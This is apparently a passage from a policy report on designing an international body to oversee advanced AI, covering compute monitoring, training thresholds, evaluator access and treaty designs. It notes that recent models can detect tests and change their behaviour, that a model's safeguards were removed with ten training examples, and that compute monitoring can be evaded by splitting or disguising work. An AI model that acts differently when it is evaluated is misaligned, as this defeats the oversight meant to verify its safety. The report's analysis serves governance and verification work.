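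The US government does cooperate where it can choose its partners and keep control. It belongs to the testing network, and in June 2026 it joined the other G7 governments in promising closer coordination on advanced AI. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to the most advanced American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). This gives Washington something valuable to offer, and it gives governments hoping for access a reason not to support an inspectorate that Washington dislikes.

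China says it favours international governance, with the UN at the centre. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, which Guterres recalled with approval in Shanghai (UN India's *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026)). In it, China backs risk-based testing, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China also voted for the panel's members. None of these steps commits China to letting foreign evaluators examine its companies' models, and the initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty.

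The United States and China have occasionally supported the same texts. In 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored another on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither was binding, and the American one dates from the Biden administration.

### The companies and the White House accord

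In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported the idea but did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

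Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had urged governments to work together but had not participated meaningfully when the UN discussed AI.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with company leaders at the White House. The industry signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord contains four voluntary steps. The steps include requirements that each company put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls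 work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Some of the accord's steps repeat what the companies already do or had promised. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

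The accord is American and has no international part. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris declaration, which does refer to international cooperation on testing. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were not among the first companies to sign the declaration, but it remains open to new signatories.

### The bodies compared

The first six rows of the table cover bodies and legal arrangements that governments have already agreed on, and the last two cover proposals.

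| Body | Breadth of mandate | Autonomy of the secretariat | Independence of the budget | Powers of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Broad: all non-military AI, but only to assess evidence | Experts serve in a personal capacity and write their own reports; UN staff assist | Low: existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | None; uses existing research |
| UN Global Dialogue | Broad: all non-military AI governance, but only to discuss it | Low: a meeting with UN support staff | Low: existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | None |
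| WAICO | Broad and loosely worded | Too new to judge | Too new to judge | Stated aim is cooperation and governance, with no mention of inspection |
| Network of institutes | Narrow: measuring and evaluating advanced models | No secretariat independent of the national institutes | None of its own; each government funds its institute | Members test models, mostly by agreement with companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Broad on rights, but with exceptions for defence, security and most research | Uses the Council of Europe's staff | Council's budget, plus payments by other parties | Governments report on themselves |
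| European Commission under the AI Act | Broad: AI sold or used in the EU | High: staff can open cases without a vote of member states | EU budget | Can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and impose fines |
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Standards, verification and meetings when AI passes set thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | To "enable verification" |
| Framework in Guterres's November 2026 call | Safety of advanced AI, plus help for poorer countries | "Independent" oversight, in a form still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated | Common testing and independent evaluation, with powers still to be negotiated |

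## Which features a body overseeing advanced AI would need

Most existing AI bodies cannot check what companies are doing, and the governments that want a stronger one have not settled its design. Studies of other international organizations offer some guidance, but control over AI is unusual because companies build the most advanced models and most of the computing power is in two countries. According to 2025 data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, were in the United States and about 15 percent were in China.

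An inspectorate would therefore have few places to watch, but it would depend heavily on two governments. When a donor leaves an aid agency, the agency loses that donor's money but can still reach the people it serves. If the United States left an AI inspectorate, the inspectors would lose access to most of what they were meant to examine.

### A specific task with adjustable limits

The evidence that a narrow mandate helps a body attract members is stronger than the evidence that it improves performance. States with different interests are more willing to join a body with a specific task and to accept majority votes in it. This holds across many fields, so it probably applies to AI. An agreement to test the most capable models requires less trust between the United States and China than an agreement to "govern AI", and overlaps less with the work of UNESCO, the International Telecommunication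 Union and the UN panel.

Poorer countries have little reason to join a body that only inspects American and Chinese companies. The Montreal Protocol used a fund to give poorer countries a reason to join, and a fund for AI skills and computing could do the same. Keeping this fund separate from inspection would mean that inspectors do not also have to provide training.

A specific mandate can also go out of date. Founders could put the purpose in the treaty and the technical limits in an annex that members change by vote, as the Montreal Protocol allows.

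### Staff who can judge the technology

IOs with more autonomy in practice got better ratings in Lall's data and were more likely to stay active in Gray's, though governments may interfere less with IOs they already value. For an AI inspectorate, the most useful freedoms are to choose which sites and models to examine and to publish a conclusion without a vote. Staff need less freedom in how they treat each country, because the American and Chinese governments would soon stop trusting the tests if they differed between the two countries' companies.

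The conditions that protected staff in Lall's data may not protect the staff of a body overseeing AI. Technical work protects a secretariat because government delegates struggle to judge it, but the American and Chinese governments can call on companies that know far more about AI than any secretariat. Alliances with outside partners would be awkward because the richest and most expert partners are the companies under inspection. Universities, national testing institutes and nonprofit evaluators would be safer allies but have less to offer.

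Recruitment would also be difficult, because AI companies pay leading researchers many times a UN salary. An agency could borrow people from companies or governments, but they would still have a reason to please their employers. The agency would probably need its own pay scale and an office near where AI researchers already live.

### Money that no single state controls

The studies of earmarked funds cover aid, so we can infer little about inspection from the size of the effects they found. An AI oversight body should avoid earmarking mainly to stay impartial, since nobody would trust an inspection that a rival had paid for. Compulsory dues are better, though a large member can still withhold them.

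A fee on chip sales could also fund the agency. If chipmakers paid 0.1 percent of $200 billion in yearly sales, the agency would receive $200 million a year, somewhat more than the IAEA's members pay in dues for inspection. But a few firms would supply nearly all of the money, and the agency's income would grow with the industry it was supposed to restrain. Fees from ships funded the European Commission of the Danube, but they did not protect it when the balance of power changed.

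### Chips and data centres

Arms control experience is most relevant to verification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many conclude that software is too easy to copy and changes too quickly for inspectors to track, and that chips are a better target because they are physical and have a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker, one of the more optimistic researchers, argues that inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled, provided governments develop the methods in advance.

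*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of chips. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table gives the ratings for five monitoring methods.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss companies' own data centres and work split among providers |
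| Power use and heat images | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognizes training from a cluster's activity | Usable now if the provider cooperates | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | A customer can spread work over several providers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

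Software of the third kind has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but most of its flags can still be false when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flags would be false. Inspectors would need other evidence to decide which flags to pursue.

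Built-in meters would count the operations a chip performs. Some Nvidia chips already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Better designs put the meter in a sealed enclosure or scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. He thinks a reasonable goal is a meter that shows signs of tampering, like the IAEA's seals, rather than one nobody can break. Older chips without meters would remain in use for years.

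Chips can also be lost to smuggling. Gomes reports that in 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Whether this is enough to matter depends on how much computing power a dangerous model requires.

### Training runs

Regulators often use the number of operations in a training run as a sign of how capable the model will be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it. Both rules relied on the companies' own figures.

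An advanced Nvidia chip such as the H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips running for three months. Together with their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 5,300 smuggled chips would need about 18 months for the same run, but less than two months for a run a tenth the size.

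The training runs that matter have been getting smaller. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases considerably less. A treaty with its limit at 10²⁶ would have missed them. Some researchers had recommended raising the EU's threshold to that level.

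In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" does not rule out that the strongest models used more. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could now produce an equally strong model with a third as many.

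A fixed threshold is a poor basis for a treaty. If methods improved threefold every year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years to catch equally capable models, and to 4 × 10²⁴ after three. Each time the limit fell, more companies and universities would have enough chips to cross it. Monitoring large clusters would still show who could train the very largest models, and Kaplan himself regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

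In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number means a better model. Companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Inspectors would also need a common set of test texts that no company had trained on.

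Inspectors could instead check what a company uses its chips for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a scheme in which each company logs the chips, hours, user, model and data for every job, then publishes the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company allowed 20 percent could actually be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than its limit. There would also be disputes over what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, because the same experiment can serve both.

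### Finished models

Inspectors can test a finished model directly instead of estimating its abilities from the chips used to train it. National institutes already do this when companies let them. However, Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) does not solve this problem. Nuclear inspectors do not face it, because uranium does not change in response to being measured. Rost bases his wider argument on his own ratings of six cases, which he offers as hypotheses.

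A test result also applies only to the version of the model that inspectors tested. Researchers cited by Gomes removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and no inspectorate can recall them.

Tests before release miss models that a company uses only internally. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of anything the company had released. If such models speed up the company's research, inspectors would need access long before a product launch.

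### An evaluator inside a company

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, recently had such access. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

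METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers could see that evidence was missing but could not evaluate it.

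METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. The terms of METR's reviews vary. For a September summary on another model, METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

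METR has considerable independence in practice but no legal right of entry, whereas an IO like the FAO has fewer powers in practice than on paper. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but a company can end such an arrangement at any time.

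A treaty could make access compulsory but would not remove the reason for the redactions. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspectors who might learn too much, and with AI the secrets are commercial as well as military. An American company would fear that anything it showed an international inspector might reach a Chinese competitor, and Chinese companies would have the same fear.

A partial remedy could borrow from the sensor that negotiators devised for the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors could examine the evidence on the company's premises and take away only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a model had passed a certain level. This works only if other governments trust the inspectors, so the staff's independence would matter more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a simpler remedy for the redactions, a subpoena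 from the US Congress, which would inform American legislators but do little to reassure China.

### Keeping up with the technology

The AI capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to METR. One metric is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. The UN General Assembly took about eleven months just to agree on how its AI panel and the Global Dialogue would work, and at that rate the time horizon would grow eightfold in the same period. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took three years to move from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to ban them. That is fast for a treaty, but the time horizon would double ten times in those three years.

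That rate is only an assumption, and the pace of progress has changed before. Epoch AI, a research group, found that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Founders therefore cannot expect a schedule of limits written into a treaty to stay sensible.

One solution is to let staff change technical limits with immediate effect, but allow a majority of members to cancel a change within, say, 30 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule has never been tested. The statistics on delegation are also of little help, because they cover decisions by governments, not by staff.

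### Votes and members

Majority voting has allowed inspectorates to act against the wishes of great powers. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 although Russia and China voted against it. In 2018, the OPCW's members let staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In both cases, a majority could establish the facts but could not guarantee a strong response. These cases are a better guide for AI than the statistics on voting, which count decisions of every kind.

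A workable compromise might let a majority approve a finding but require broader agreement, including from the United States and China, to impose a penalty. Neither government could suppress the evidence, though each could protect its own companies from punishment. Other members could still act on a finding at home, for example by keeping the company's model out of their markets.

Going by the figures on computing clusters, a body without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. It could still influence American and Chinese companies by setting conditions for selling to customers in its member countries, as the EU's AI Act does. This would be less effective for models that a company keeps for its own use.

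### The main designs

The most common proposal is an agency like the IAEA, which could set standards, inspect companies and help poorer countries use AI safely. Governments already understand how such an agency works. Critics cited by Hatz reply that the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules, that AI changes faster than an IO can, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The IAEA also began with powers over materials that few people could make or move, which is nearly true of chips but not of finished models.

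In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An international organization would check whether each government regulated its AI developers properly, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed. The proposal borrows from aviation and finance. Foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter laboratories, which makes the idea easier for the United States and China to accept, and the trade restrictions give outsiders a reason to comply.

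A regulator that looks good on paper can still miss a dangerous model, just as American regulators missed the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX. FATF's experience suggests that governments would quickly pass the required laws but might seldom use them. Trade restrictions would also be hard to impose on the two countries that supply most of the technology.

A joint AI laboratory could be modelled on CERN, the European physics centre that many governments fund together. Lewis Ho and colleagues discussed a modest version in 2023 that would do only safety research. This would avoid most disputes about inspection, and the results would be useful even if some countries stayed out. But the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and those companies might not share their best models. CERN has less trouble with sharing because particle physicists have few trade secrets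 to protect.

The ambitious version would give an international body a monopoly on the most dangerous AI work. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead and rejected it. A monopoly would greatly reduce racing between companies, but inspectors would still have to find secret projects, and the companies would have to give up their main business.

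Other proposals start with a club of leading states. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that refuse to take part. Haydn Belfield, according to Ansari, combines an inspection agency with an agreement on chips modelled on the NPT and an American-led partnership to build advanced AI. A small group can agree faster, and Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties negotiated among few countries appeared to do better. But China would see an American-led club much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

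The argument for universal membership is that AI risks cross borders and rules made by a few countries cannot contain them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a system centred on the UN and warns that current efforts are fragmented. Chinese institutions and companies wrote much of it, and its position is close to the Chinese government's. Universal membership would give countries that only use AI a say in how others build it, but it would also slow negotiations and probably weaken the rules.

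The two can be combined, because a club can admit any state that meets its conditions. FATF shows that a small group's standards can reach far beyond its members. For AI, the club would have to include both the United States and China from the start, or it would become one side's alliance.

### Signs that a body will be ignored

The following signs are based on different kinds of evidence, and nobody has tested them together. Several often occur in the same international organization, so simply counting them would exaggerate the danger.

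- Staff have independence only on paper. At the FAO, committees of delegates took over work that the constitution assigns to the director-general.
- Any member can block a finding or an inspection. Russia ended the joint UN and OPCW investigation in Syria with a veto.
- Much of the money depends on one donor's wishes. This matters most where the donor also has companies under inspection.
- Good people avoid the posts, or leave as soon as a company makes them an offer. The Caribbean Community had this trouble in Georgetown.
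- Another body has the same mandate. Governments and companies can then choose whichever asks less of them, as exporters did when they moved intellectual property to the trade talks.
- Nobody has to act on the findings. FATF's lists work, as far as they do, because banks or governments expect losses. The IPCC has no such audience.
- The leading AI states are outside. The evidence here comes mainly from the concentration of chips and companies, because survival studies found no general rule that an IO dies when a powerful member leaves.

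The last two signs are probably the most serious. An agency with poor pay and an overlapping mandate can still be useful if the United States and China take part and someone acts on its findings.

### A strong charter and a weak agency

In a hypothetical example, 120 states, including the United States and China, set up an International AI Inspectorate in 2028. Its charter lets staff propose policy, draft the budget and set the agenda. Members decide by majority, and inspectors may visit any declared data centre. The charter scores 4 for formal autonomy on Lall's six-point index.

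Within two years, a committee of government delegates is writing the policies and the agenda. Staff still draft the budget, but members decide everything by consensus because no one wants to outvote the largest contributors. The agency scores 1 for actual autonomy. Lall's regression would predict a donor rating about 0.33 lower, on a 0-to-1 scale, than for an agency that worked as the charter describes.

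The inspections weaken in the same way. Suppose there are 200 declared data centres, and a company could gain 10 units by secretly breaking the rules at one of them but would lose 40 if governments punished it. The charter provides for 100 random visits a year, which gives a 50 percent chance of detection. If punishment always follows detection, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, more than the gain of 10, so the company has good reason to comply.

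But the agency cannot fill its posts, so inspectors make only 40 visits, and the chance of detection falls to 20 percent. Host governments delay half of the visits until the evidence is gone, which cuts the chance of detection to 10 percent. Members then act on one finding in five. The expected loss is now 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.8, far less than the gain of 10. The charter has not changed, so a survey of written powers would still rank the agency among the strongest IOs.

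### The case for starting weak

Founders might reasonably give an AI body less power than this research recommends. The American government rejects centralized international control of AI, and China stresses national sovereignty. If independent inspectors would keep both countries from joining, a modest forum that includes them could achieve more than a strong agency without them. Downs and colleagues would reply that states can easily join an agreement that requires little of them. Still, regular contact and shared test methods have some value, even if they don't restrain anyone at first.

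Governments have sometimes strengthened weak arrangements, as they did with the trade system when they created the WTO. IAEA inspectors got wider powers after missing Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and ICAO's members eventually agreed to publish its audits. But people remember these cases more readily than the arrangements that stayed weak. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after fifty years, and many of the economic organizations that Gray studied were dormant for years.

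Several of the successful cases followed a visible failure, such as a secret weapons programme or an oil spill, that left governments time to respond. Governments might not get that chance with AI, because an accident could be too severe or the technology could move too quickly. Founders who accept a weak start could make it easier to strengthen the body later by setting an early review date and letting a majority add powers. Requiring unanimous consent would let the states with the most to hide block any new power.
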